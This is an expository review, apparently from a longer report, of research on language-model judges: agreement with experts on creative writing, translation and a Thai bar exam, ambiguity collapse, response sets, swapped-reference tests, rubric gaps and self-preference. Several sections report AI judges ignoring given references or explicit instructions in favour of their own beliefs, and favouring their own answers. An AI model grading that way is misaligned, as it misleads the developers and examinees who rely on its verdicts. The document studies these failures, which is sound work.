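Researchers have compared model judges with expert writers more often on creative writing. Ten experts applied 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity to 48 stories for *Art or Artifice?* (2023). *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) describes them as creative writing professors, literary agents and writers with graduate training, and reports that their overall results correlated at .69. They agreed only moderately on individual tests, and the models of 2023 couldn't reproduce their verdicts. In a follow-up, *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025), a model judge that compared each story with a reference story reached 75% pairwise accuracy against human assessments.

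*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar figure on 2,480 pairs of stories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model tested, agreed with human preferences 73% of the time. But those preferences came from Reddit users, not critics or professional writers.

General models did much worse in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), where 14 of them picked the preferred text only 53.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that 11 professional writing evaluators set the standard after eight hours of training with the rubric. The texts in each pair matched in length and had no grammatical or factual errors, so the judges had to rely on creativity, style and emotional effect.

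A study of school marking found the opposite. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) used 899 answers to eight English Language questions from mock exams for 16-year-olds in the UK. GPT-5.5's weighted kappa with the two examiners averaged .75, while the examiners' kappa with each other was .65. Fox and colleagues work for a company that sells AI marking, but the design of their comparison is fair because it measures the model against each examiner separately.

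However, the exam isn't in English Literature, and the sample question asks for a description or a story. Of the question's 40 marks, 16 are for vocabulary, sentence structure, spelling and punctuation. The answers also cover the full range of ability. A judge can tell a fluent answer from a barely literate one without much literary taste, and *Beyond Correctness* had removed that kind of difference.

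Some rules of poetry can be checked line by line, but model judges don't always check them. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models* (2025), two scholars of classical Chinese poetry scored 150 Tang-style poems by three models. They rated Qwen's poems far above Gemma's (4.53 against 3.76), partly because Gemma broke the rules of prosody. The model judges rated the two almost equally and didn't penalise the violations.

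Judges may also do worse on texts written by models than on texts written by people, as BenGER's judge did on legal answers. *CLIN* (2026) compared seven model judges' creativity scores with human ratings of short Persian literary texts. The average correlation was .34 for texts by people and .20 for texts by models.

### Judging translations

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Literary Translation*, used Claude Opus 4.5 to score Chinese translations of English sentences containing metaphors and similes. They compared it with three other model judges on 12,000 translations by six systems, but not with human judges, because people who know both languages and have literary expertise are scarce and expensive.

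The four judges agreed 88.9% of the time on which of two systems was better. They agreed less on single translations, where Kendall's tau between pairs of judges was .36 to .62. Lin and colleagues conclude that their evaluation captures real differences in quality. But all four judges could share a preference for smooth Chinese over a metaphor that the English author deliberately made strange.

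## What does a model judge do when the experts disagree?

An agreement figure shows how often a judge and the experts differ, but not which side the judge takes when the experts are split. Finding that out requires several experts and several models to judge the same answers under the same instructions. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* did this in early 2026 with a mock Thai bar exam.

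### The Thai bar study

Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council wrote three questions on partnership and company law, each worth 10 points, and the reference answers. Forty-two people preparing for the bar and eight language models sat the exam, though the examiners didn't know models were taking part. Each examiner graded all 50 answers to one question. The other two then graded the answers of five candidates, including Claude Opus 4.6, so 15 answers received three independent grades each.

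Twenty-six models graded the same 15 answers. Examiners and models all worked from the question, the reference answer, the candidate's answer and the Bar Council's grading regulation, which sets these points:

| Reasoning | Result matches the reference | Result differs |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 | 0 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 | 1–2 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 | – |
| Good | 7–8 | 2–4 |
| Very good | 9–10 | – |

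Over all 15 answers, alpha was .36 for the examiners and .77 for the three models the researchers studied most closely, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. Nearly all of the difference came from one question. On its five answers, alpha was .68 for the models and −.34 for the examiners, who disagreed more than they would have by chance. On the ten answers to the other two questions, alpha was .75 for both groups.

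The models agreed partly because they had the same documents. Their alpha over all 15 answers fell from .77 to .57 without the regulation and to .47 without the reference answer.

Graders sometimes gave the same score for different reasons. One examiner gave an answer on partnership debts 4 points and commented that it failed to reach the correct conclusion. Claude and Gemini also gave it 4 points, but they judged the conclusion correct and the reasoning weak.

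### A right result without its statute

The examiners disagreed on a question about an electrical company whose shareholders had replaced its directors. The company registered the change two days later. Before the official gazette published it, two of the former directors bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. Can the seller demand the price from the company?

The reference answer is yes. Section 1023 of the Thai Civil and Commercial Code generally lets the company rely on the registered change to argue that the two men no longer had authority to bind it. But Section 1023/1 removes this defence when the other party acted in good faith. Nothing suggests that the seller knew about the new directors, so the company has to pay.

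One candidate reached the same result with a shorter argument. The candidate wrote that the gazette had not published the change, so outsiders could not be taken to know about it, and that buying refrigerators was within the company's purpose under Section 66. The candidate never mentioned Section 1023/1. Examiner A gave the answer 1 point, examiner B gave it 7 and examiner C gave it 8.

A thinks the candidate left out the only rule that makes the company pay. Under the general rule in Section 1023, the seller would lose. Section 66 doesn't change that, because people with no authority to make a purchase can still make one that suits the company's purpose. A lawyer who argued the case this way would give the judge no legal ground for the result. On this view, the reasoning is unusable and the regulation allows at most 1 point.

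B and C could answer that the candidate had understood the case. Section 1023/1 protects outsiders who deal with a company in good faith, and the candidate explained why this seller could not be expected to know of the change. The candidate left out only the name of a provision, which a practising lawyer can look up. On this view the reasoning is good but incomplete, which is worth 7 or 8 points. The regulation has no rule on whether leaving out a decisive provision makes the reasoning unusable or only imperfect, so it supports both views.

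The score of 1 is harder to defend than the strict view behind it. The second part of the question, worth half the points, was about a contract signed by the new directors, and the candidate got the right result there too. Under the regulation, examiners must grade each issue separately. An examiner who gave almost nothing for the first part but found the reasoning in the second acceptable or good would give about 3 or 4 points in total.

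### Where the models landed

Two other answers to this question divided the examiners in the same way.

| Answer | A | B | C | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

All three models flagged that the first answer omitted Section 1023/1. They rated its reasoning "acceptable", a category that none of the three examiners had used.

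The researchers counted a model as siding with B and C if it gave the three answers an average score of at least 5. Of the 26 models, 22 did. Sixteen of those had averages between 6 and 8, the range that B and C used, while four were a little below it and two above. Three more models averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, came near A, with an average of 2.3, but it still gave one of the answers 5.5, so no model took A's view on all three.

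The 22 models included large and small ones from many developers. How well a model did in the exam made no difference either. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20 out of 30 as a candidate and Grok 4.1 Fast scored only 8, but both sided with the majority as judges.

Some models gave scores close to those of B and C but did not grade the same way. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the three answers 7.5 to 8 points for their correct results, even though its explanations described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete. The scores of the 22 models also agreed with one another less than those of the three closely studied models, with an alpha of .56 over all 15 answers.

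### How selection removes the minority view

Benchmark developers usually try several models and keep the one that agrees best with their experts. They might measure agreement by comparing each model's score with the examiners' average, which is 5.3 for the first answer. A judge that agrees with A and gives 1 point is off by 4.3 points, while one that agrees with B and gives 7 is off by 1.7. If the two judges do equally well on everything else, the developers will drop the one that agrees with A. A judge that gives 5.5, a score no examiner chose, would beat both because it is off by only 0.2.

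Using the majority's verdict instead of the average directly favours B's view. The alternative annotator test, which rewards conformity, also tends to favour it. When developers choose several judges this way, the judges' agreement may look like independent support for the majority, even though any judge with a different view has already been removed.

However, the researchers had not chosen these 26 models for their agreement with the examiners, so selection can't explain why none of them shared A's view. The study doesn't establish the reason. The models may have learned similar standards from similar training data, or they may tend to reward a correct result and avoid very low scores.

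### How much three answers can support

The contested pattern comes from three answers to one question and one dissenting examiner, so we don't know how common A's view is among Thai examiners. The rarer it is, the less surprising it is that none of the 26 models shared it. If a third of examiners held this view, and each model were like an examiner picked at random, the chance that none of the 26 would share it would be about 1 in 38,000. If one examiner in twenty held it, the chance would be about 1 in 4. The models are also not independent of one another, so 26 of them provide less evidence than 26 separate examiners would.

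A may also have held a considered view or just graded harshly, but general harshness explains little of the gap. On the other 12 answers, A averaged 5.5 points, against 6.3 for B and 6.1 for C, and gave two of those answers the highest score of the three graders. On the contested answers, A scored more than 5 points below both B and C.

But A objected to the two answers for different reasons. In the first, A criticized the missing section. In the second, A wrote that the candidate had ignored the difference between registering the change and publishing it, and had reached the right conclusion "by a wrong route". The models' explanations also differ on this second answer. According to Claude's, the candidate relied on good faith under Section 1023/1, while according to Gemini's, the candidate didn't name the section. The examiners did not discuss their grades or agree on a common approach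 beforehand, so we can't tell whether A would have kept the score of 1 after hearing from B and C.

The examiners also agreed that the law required the company to pay and differed only on how heavily to penalize an omission, so the study doesn't show that a model judge would fail a candidate who followed a minority legal opinion. Its results show that models can reach a high alpha even when none of them shares one qualified examiner's view, and that the overall figure alone would not reveal this.

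### Ambiguity collapse

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) argues that this is part of a wider problem. Ambiguity collapse occurs when a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model settles on one, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally choose between them. The term may have several distinct meanings, such as "harmful", which can refer to physical or emotional harm, or it may have one meaning but no sharp boundary, such as "tall". "Good reasoning" in the Thai regulation is probably the second kind. A more detailed rubric can separate the meanings of a word, but borderline cases usually remain.

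Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an American insurance case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning. It said that the installation did count and explained why, but other prompts produced the opposite answer. They object that even a consistent answer would have been a problem, because "landscaping" could mean changing the look of the land or maintaining its plants, and the case depended on which meaning applied. A judge would ordinarily compare the possible meanings and publish reasons that a higher court could reject.

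People also routinely settle ambiguous terms, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models are different because a single model may settle the same term for a huge number of users, its confident prose makes the answer look final, and users usually have nobody to appeal to. If many models choose the same interpretation, people may come to believe that no other existed.

The argument from Gur-Arieh and colleagues is conceptual, illustrated with examples, and hard to test with agreement data. They take disagreement between judge models about a principle as a sign that it has several reasonable interpretations, and they see a risk of false consensus when the models agree. But agreement may also mean that the answer is clear, as it seems to have been for most of the Thai essays. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what qualified people would accept. The Thai study helps because it includes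 evidence of an expert view that the models left out.

### The case for following the majority

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also report the case for using models to interpret legal texts. Supporters say that a model can approximate how most readers understand the words, and that it limits judges' freedom to pick whichever dictionary supports the result they want.

The argument is stronger for exam grading. The candidate who left out Section 1023/1 would get 1 point from A and 7 from B for the same work, and candidates don't choose their examiners. A judge that always follows the majority removes this luck. In this case it would also have helped the candidate, because the minority view was the harsh one. Exam boards already have examiners practise on the same scripts to reduce such differences, and few people would call this a loss of legitimate diversity.

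According to Nagl, German law requires each examiner to apply the same standards to every script for a given task, but allows different examiners to have different standards. A single model judge could in principle treat all candidates more equally than the law requires, but no one has tested whether model judges of legal answers keep to one standard across scripts and versions.

But a majority of three examiners is a weak basis for that standard. If 40% of all examiners took the strict view, that view would have a majority on about 35% of randomly chosen panels of three. Which model judge looked best would then depend on who was on the panel.

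The majority's authority also depends on what the experts disagree about. A majority of examiners can reasonably decide how many points to deduct for an omission, because each answer needs one grade and candidates deserve equal treatment, but it shouldn't decide that a defensible answer is wrong. German law forbids marking such exam answers wrong, and a Shafi'i ruling isn't a mistake just because a panel has two Hanafi jurists and one Shafi'i jurist. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful, but a judge can return a single grade and still recognise that more than one conclusion deserves a good grade.

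### Letting experts mark every acceptable verdict

Most tests of model judges cannot show what a judge does when experts disagree, because each expert gives only one verdict. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call this forced choice. They propose using a response set instead, in which the expert marks every reasonable verdict. They use "rating indeterminacy" for cases in which more than one verdict is correct.

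A forced choice between pass and fail doesn't show how strongly experts disagree. Suppose six of ten law professors pass an essay and four fail it. The four may think that a pass would be a serious mistake, or they may think that either verdict is fine and lean slightly towards failing it. The votes are the same in both cases, but if a model judge passes the essay, four professors would consider that an error in the first case and none would in the second.

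Models also differ in how they choose between two verdicts that both seem reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues measured how often a model that chose the negative answer, when allowed only one, would also accept the positive answer. For the fluency of summaries, the rate ranged from about 10% to 53% across models. Two models can therefore accept the same verdicts on a text and still give different answers when they must choose one.

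The conference version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, also tests the usual way of choosing a judge, which is by its agreement with forced human labels. The chosen judge had to decide which texts to block or estimate how many texts had a certain property. Across 11 tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen this way performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. In one case, the usual method selected GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge fluency, which increased the error in the estimated share of fluent texts by 28 percentage points.

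The 31% is the worst case, and the models are old. The tasks involved qualities such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency, not legal or religious arguments. Guerdan and colleagues also had only people's forced choices, not their response sets, so they calculated what the sets would be under different assumptions, using the range they had measured in the models. The experiment shows how badly forced labels can mislead, but not how often they do so with real experts.

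An invented example shows how the choice of judge can change. A panel grades ten essays as pass or fail. Six have only one verdict that any expert would accept. On the other four, every expert would accept either verdict, but most lean towards a pass.

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the six clear essays | 4 | 6 |
| Passes among the four open essays | 4 | 1 |
| Agreement with the majority's forced choice | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
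| Verdicts that the experts accept | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Judge X scores higher under forced choice, where each expert must pick one verdict, even though it made two mistakes that no expert would defend. Judge Y departed from the majority only where the experts considered both verdicts reasonable, so it scores higher with response sets, which let experts select every verdict they consider reasonable.

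Guerdan and colleagues recommend a finer measure, for which the judge also gives a response set, listing every verdict it accepts. For each possible verdict, the measure takes the share of experts who accept it, subtracts 1 if the judge accepts it or 0 if the judge doesn't, and squares the difference. The judge's error is the sum of these squares. Suppose all three experts accept a pass for an essay and two of them also accept a fail, so the shares are 1 and .67. A judge that accepts both verdicts has an error of 0² + .33², or about .11. A judge that accepts only a pass has an error of 0² + .67², or about .44. Accepting both verdicts therefore gives a lower error when the essay is open to either, but a judge can't do well by accepting both on every essay, because it would be wrong about the clear ones.

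Experts have to do more work to provide response sets, but they may not need to provide one for every answer. In the experiments, response sets for 100 items were enough to estimate the rest and choose judges almost as good as those chosen with all the sets. The method needs a fixed list of verdicts, so it would suit the Thai regulation's categories better than a score from 1 to 100.

Response sets don't automatically protect a minority view. If developers count a verdict as acceptable only when at least half of the experts accept it, a verdict with one supporter among three is still excluded. The wording of the question also matters. A Hanafi jurist asked which rulings he would give himself will leave out the Shafi'i one, but he may include it if asked which rulings are valid within Sunni law.

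Response sets would have shown how strongly the examiners disagreed about the Thai essays. If A had also accepted 5 or 6 points for the first answer, the scores from Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro would have been within the range that A considered reasonable. If A had accepted nothing above 1, those scores would have contradicted a view that A firmly held. Each examiner gave only one score, so we don't know which was the case.

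## Do a judge's own beliefs override the standard it is given?

A reference answer or rubric improves grading only if the judge applies it even when the judge would have answered differently. Gemini seemed to apply Catholic guidance this way in one FaithfulBench conversation, but researchers have mostly studied the problem with factual questions. With such questions, they can see what a model answers on its own, treat that answer as its belief, and then give it a reference answer that contradicts it.

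### Swapping the reference answer

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, deliberately gave 13 judges wrong reference answers. One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is Shere Khan, the tiger, and the replacement was Bing Russell, an American actor. Silly as it is, the answer "Bing Russell" should then pass, because the judge's task is only to compare the answer with the reference. The experiment worked as follows:

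1. Lee and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of three collections of factual questions and 452 from a fourth.
2. They replaced each reference answer with a wrong one. In a *random swap*, the replacement came from another question with the same type of answer, such as a person or a number. In a *plausible swap*, GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that sounded right, for example that Iceland is made up of glaciers, where the original reference said volcanoes.
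3. GPT-4o wrote two short answers to each question, one containing the original reference and one containing the replacement.
4. Each judge graded both answers against the original reference, and then both against the replacement. Each time, it should have passed the answer that matched and failed the other.

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that follow the reference. The main measure is the gap between the two conditions:

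gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of 0. So does a judge that fails every answer, because it scores 50% in both conditions, so the gap means little without the accuracies behind it. These are results for the collection of science questions, in per cent and percentage points:

| Judge | Original references | Random swaps | Gap, random swaps | Gap, plausible swaps |
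|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 41.1 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 57.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 13.8 | 3.5 |

The first two accuracy columns are for the random-swap test. GPT-4o scored 49.8%, about what it would have scored by failing every answer. It did fail most of them, passing 14.0% of the answers that matched the swapped reference and 14.5% of those that didn't, so its verdicts barely depended on whether an answer matched the reference.

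GPT-5 passed 98.8% of the matching answers, and its accuracy fell by less than 3 points on each of the four collections. This seems inconsistent with the claim by Lee and colleagues that all the judges lost substantial accuracy and that more capable models are no safer. They base the claim about capability on comparisons between model sizes within open-model families. In Qwen 2.5, the gap grew from 42.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter version to 57.6 for the 72-billion-parameter version, but in Llama 3.1 it shrank from 48.0 points for the small version to 41.1 for the large one.

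Capability depends on training as well as size. Developers trained GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen 3 to work through a problem at length before answering. In Qwen 3 30B, the reasoning version had a much smaller gap than the ordinary one. But in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3, the gap only fell from 44.3 to 40.0, so reasoning may help only when the model is already strong enough.

The remaining errors were also different. On the science questions with random swaps, GPT-5 marked wrong only 1.2% of the answers that matched the reference, but it accepted 8.2% of the true answers that contradicted it. The larger Qwen reasoning model accepted about a quarter of these true answers. An examiner in an interpretive field should sometimes accept an answer that contradicts the reference, although a quiz marker who has to follow the answer sheet should not.

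### Is belief the cause?

The judges might have failed because the altered references confused them, regardless of what they believed. To test this, Lee and colleagues found questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the new reference. One question asked for a word meaning the separation of church and state. The original reference was "separationism", which they replaced with GPT-4o's answer, "secularism". With these swaps the gap nearly disappeared, so judges can follow an altered reference when they agree with it.

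This control is less clean than it looks, because on these questions the original reference contradicts the judge's belief. A judge that puts its beliefs above the reference should therefore do worse with the original than with the swap, but accuracy was almost the same with both. The judges may have had low confidence in their own answers to these questions, or the original references may have been close enough to those answers to accept. For example, "separationism" differs much less from "secularism" than Bing Russell does from Shere Khan.

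Other results still make belief the most likely cause. The gap was larger when the swapped reference named somebody famous, such as Dwayne Johnson, than when it named somebody obscure. It was small for facts that change quickly, which a model has less reason to be sure of, and larger for facts that never change. Lee and colleagues also read 50 explanations from cases that GPT-4o had graded correctly at first but got wrong when asked to reason step by step. In all 50, it used its own knowledge to dispute the reference. In the Mowgli case, it noted that the right answer was Shere Khan and failed the answer that matched the reference.

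### What prompting fixed

Lee and colleagues tried several prompts with GPT-4o. On science questions, telling the model to rely only on the reference cut the gap from 48.7 points to 34.1 for random swaps, but only from 22.0 to 20.2 for plausible ones. Worked examples of swapped references didn't help on these questions.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for plausible swaps on all four collections, to 17.8 points on the science questions and about 2 on two of the others. But it raised the gap for random swaps on three of the four, to 66.2 points on the science questions. The extra reasoning apparently led GPT-4o to check the reference against the model's existing knowledge and reject absurd references. No one has shown that the same prompts would affect GPT-5, whose gap was already small.

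### Answering from a passage

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, seem to reach a more pessimistic conclusion about strong models. They gave a model a passage that contradicted its memory, told it to answer only from the passage, and offered four choices. In a version revised to include GPT-5.2, that model's accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its memory implausibly than when the passage agreed with it. Sun and colleagues call this the largest such drop among their six models, although their results show a drop of about 46 points for the older Qwen2.5-14B.

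They also tested the reverse, telling the models to ignore the passage and answer from memory. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted its memory, and to 71.8% when an implausible one did. The model therefore had trouble keeping the two sources apart, rather than simply favoring its own beliefs, and either source could influence its answer when the task called for the other.

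This is compatible with GPT-5's good result as a judge. GPT-5.2 is a different model, possibly running with a different amount of reasoning, and it was answering questions. GPT-5 only had to check whether a short answer matched a short reference, which takes very little knowledge. Sun and colleagues found that conflict barely mattered in their least demanding task, where the model only had to copy the relevant sentence from the passage. Both papers fit the view that a model's beliefs interfere more when the task requires more knowledge. Grading a legal or theological argument requires a lot of knowledge, so GPT-5's result on short answers may overstate how well it would grade such arguments.

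Sun and colleagues tested one judge, GPT-4o, on 50 answers. Its average kappa with two human annotators was .79, compared with .90 between the annotators. In one case, a passage recommended treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether home treatment is possible, and the reference answer was "Yes". The model being judged repeated the passage, and GPT-4o rejected the reply because the advice was dangerous.

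They suggest the problem may be worse in frontier models, partly because GPT-5.2 did badly when told to answer from memory. But in that test, the model relied on the passage instead of its memory, which is the opposite of a judge overriding its reference. Until somebody tests GPT-5.2 or a later model as a judge in this setting, GPT-5's near-zero gap is the better evidence on simple answers.

### Grading questions the judge cannot answer

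A judge without a reference answer has only its own knowledge to go by. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions and their solutions, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Three people marked each of 1,200 model answers as correct or incorrect. Five of the models that had answered the questions then served as judges, so the researchers knew which questions each judge could answer.

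These are GPT-4o's kappas with the human experts when it had to pick the correct answer from a pair:

| | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions it had answered correctly | .78 | .86 | .92 |
| Questions it had got wrong | .30 | .16 | .83 |

Without an expert's reference, GPT-4o judged answers well only on questions it could answer itself. When it had to write its own reference first, it judged even worse on the questions it got wrong, because it then compared each answer with its own mistake. Giving it the expert's reference fixed most of this problem. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, sometimes judged better with an expert's reference than GPT-4o did without one.

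The judges are all older models, and newer ones can answer far more of these questions. A model's ability to judge answers is probably still linked to its ability to solve the question itself, but this now matters on harder questions. In a recent example, GPT-5.6 Sol graded well on the Hamlet parody when it had the expert's answer but misread the speech without it.

A reference helps only if it is right. Krumdick and colleagues checked the references GPT-4 had written for the 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. They also edited good references to make them wrong. On questions GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' overall agreement with the experts (kappa) was .69 with good references, .46 with none and .21 with the wrong ones. The judges often followed the wrong reference and marked correct answers wrong, though occasionally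 a judge noticed the mistake and overruled the reference.

GPT-4o, one of these judges, was also the model that rejected most of the swapped science references. This is probably because the random swaps were obviously wrong, while a finance solution with a wrong step still looks like an expert's work. If so, judges mainly resist references with obvious errors and follow those with errors subtle enough to do harm.

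### From wrong facts to rival doctrines

A rival doctrine should be easier for a judge to accept than a wrong fact. The answer "Bing Russell" contradicts what a model has learned about *The Jungle Book*. But a model can learn without contradiction that Hanafi jurists reject funeral prayers for an absent body and Shafi'i jurists allow them. If the prompt names the school, the judge can apply its ruling without endorsing it. Plausible swaps are more like this case than random swaps are, and they caused less damage.

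But the judge may be mistaken about what a school teaches. If most of the texts it learned from present the Shafi'i view as the Islamic one, a correct Hanafi reference will look like an error to it, just as a swapped fact does. A reference may also conflict with the judge's view of what is harmful. GPT-4o failed the toothache answer because the advice was harmful, and a judge might likewise fail a strict religious ruling on divorce or the end of life. The judge's own beliefs can affect its grade more when answers are long, because it has to decide whether an argument is sound and can't just look for a match.

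In law exams, the judge is supposed to use its own knowledge. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, instructs its judges to give credit for departures from the reference solution only if they are legally sound, which a judge can't determine by comparing texts. If it passes a sound answer that the reference contradicts, as GPT-5 sometimes did with true facts, it is doing its job. A judge with a gap of zero might fail every defensible alternative. But the legal knowledge a judge needs to recognise such an alternative can also lead it to mark down one that conflicts with its own beliefs.

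Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that even a correct reference can mislead a judge when many answers are acceptable. Their judges looked for errors in summaries of news articles. When the judges were given the article, a larger share of the errors they reported were real. Giving them a correct reference summary as well removed 82% of that improvement. On questions with a single right answer, a reference helped. The judges probably mistook harmless differences from the reference summary for errors, and a judge of literary essays could easily do the same with a new reading. News summaries are very different from literary criticism, but both allow more than one good answer.

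### When the standard leaves the choice open

A judge can also apply its own values without contradicting its instructions, because rubrics rarely cover everything. Suppose a rubric for essays on *Othello* lists originality and support from the text but doesn't weight them. One essay has a bold thesis with thin evidence, and another defends a familiar reading thoroughly. To choose between them, the judge has to decide for itself how much originality matters relative to textual support.

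*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simple criteria such as completeness and brevity. GPT-6.1-sol judged 400 comparisons in which each answer was better on some criteria and the rubric didn't settle which mattered more. In 29.8% of them, it named a winner without stating the assumption that decided it. In a separate test, six open models with reasoning switched off had explicit instructions to declare such cases undecided, but still named winners in 9% to 81% of them. When a model picked the same answer whichever one came first, it was always the answer that won on more criteria, even though the instructions forbade deciding that way.

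Counting criteria is hardly an ideological belief, and Pan and colleagues make no claim about the judges' motives. Still, a person who reads the verdict can't tell that the rubric didn't produce it. Even detailed rubrics leave such choices to the judge. In OpenAI's method for detecting political bias in ChatGPT, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss, the judge has to decide what counts as one-sided coverage in borderline cases.

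### Evidence from politics and contested law

Models have leanings on contested legal questions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked 40 models how they would have voted in 1,749 cases that the US Supreme Court had decided since 2006. It placed the models and the justices on a single scale, based on who voted with whom. Every model on the scale was to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, two moderate conservatives. But a model that would have voted with the liberal justices may still be able to grade a conservative argument fairly.

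Two studies of political bias suggest that a judge's leanings have a limited effect on its grading. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges that differed politically in its own tests, with Grok-4.1 furthest to the right, GPT-4.1-mini furthest to the left and Claude 3.7 Sonnet near the middle. When they scored the political alignment of other models' answers, agreement between them (kappa) was .84 to .91. They also scored three control answers, where positive numbers meant left-leaning. The left-wing answer averaged 50.1, the right-wing one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5. The judges gave the balanced answer very similar scores, so they may share a midpoint that is slightly off-centre. But there was only one balanced answer, and it may itself have leaned slightly to the left.

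In *Poli-Bias* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 compared pairs of answers about international conflicts and scored how far they favoured one country. Hiding the countries' names had only a minor effect on its scores, whereas it should have had a larger one if Claude had strong sympathies for particular countries. Rankings of the tested models by GLM-4.7, a judge from another developer, were consistent with Claude's.

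These judges had to detect a political position or a double standard. Neither study required a judge to give high marks under a political standard that the judge would reject, such as a conservative theory of constitutional interpretation.

The closest test of that kind comes from medicine. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria and left the answers unchanged. They expected every verdict to flip, but only 16.8% did for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. These low rates should not be attributed to the judge's medical beliefs, because the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small, outdated model that judged poorly in general. It flipped only 37.7% of its verdicts when the criterion stayed the same and the *answer* was reversed. Some verdicts may also have been right not to flip. If one criterion requires the answer to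 recommend a scan and its reverse requires the answer to advise against one, an answer that doesn't mention scans fails both.

### One set of answers, two schools

No published test seems to have had a model judge grade the same answers by the standards of two rival schools in law, religion or literary criticism. Such a test would need qualified scholars, but little else beyond what the swapped-reference experiment used. One question could come from the dispute over funeral prayers.

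1. Researchers ask the judge the question several times without naming a school, to see which view it favours.
2. A Hanafi and a Shafi'i scholar each write a sound answer and a weak one. The weak answer reaches the school's conclusion by a bad argument.
3. The judge grades all four answers by the Hanafi standard and then, in a fresh conversation, by the Shafi'i standard.
4. Several other scholars from each school grade the answers by their own school's standard, which shows how closely the experts agree.

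The correct verdicts would be:

| Answer | By the Hanafi standard | By the Shafi'i standard |
|---|---|---|
| Sound Hanafi argument | Pass | Fail |
| Weak Hanafi argument | Fail | Fail |
| Sound Shafi'i argument | Fail | Pass |
| Weak Shafi'i argument | Fail | Fail |

Without the weak answers, a judge could get every verdict right by checking only the conclusion, and GPT-5 has already shown it can do this with facts.

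The researchers would need many questions, including some on which the judge favours the Hanafi view and some on which it favours the Shafi'i view. With only one question, the judge might do worse under the Shafi'i standard just because that rubric was harder to apply. Suppose its verdicts were 90% accurate when the standard matched its own view and 75% accurate when it didn't, whichever school that was. That 15-point gap could be due to the judge's own view, but not to one school's rubric being harder to apply.

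American constitutional law might be the easiest place to start testing whether an AI judge's beliefs override its rubric, since researchers already have the models' votes in 1,749 cases. Professors who favour opposing theories of interpretation could write the rubrics, and the AI judge would grade the same student essays under both theories.

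## Do model judges favour answers written by themselves or their relatives?

Benchmark developers often have a model grade its own answers alongside other models' answers. This risks self-preference, in which a judge tends to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency towards answers by other models from the same developer or model line.

Counting how often a judge picks its own answer doesn't measure favouritism, because that answer may be the best one. In a medical test from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the seven other judges also ranked those answers second out of eight on average.

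A model that prefers its own answers more than half the time is not necessarily biased, because its answers may be better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an example with older models in *Beyond the Surface*. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time, but three unrelated models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had slightly undervalued them.

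### Two ways to separate bias from quality

One solution is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the Stanford-led study behind the Opus figure, had eight models rank the same eight answers to each question. For each answer they calculated:

rank bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the answer's own model

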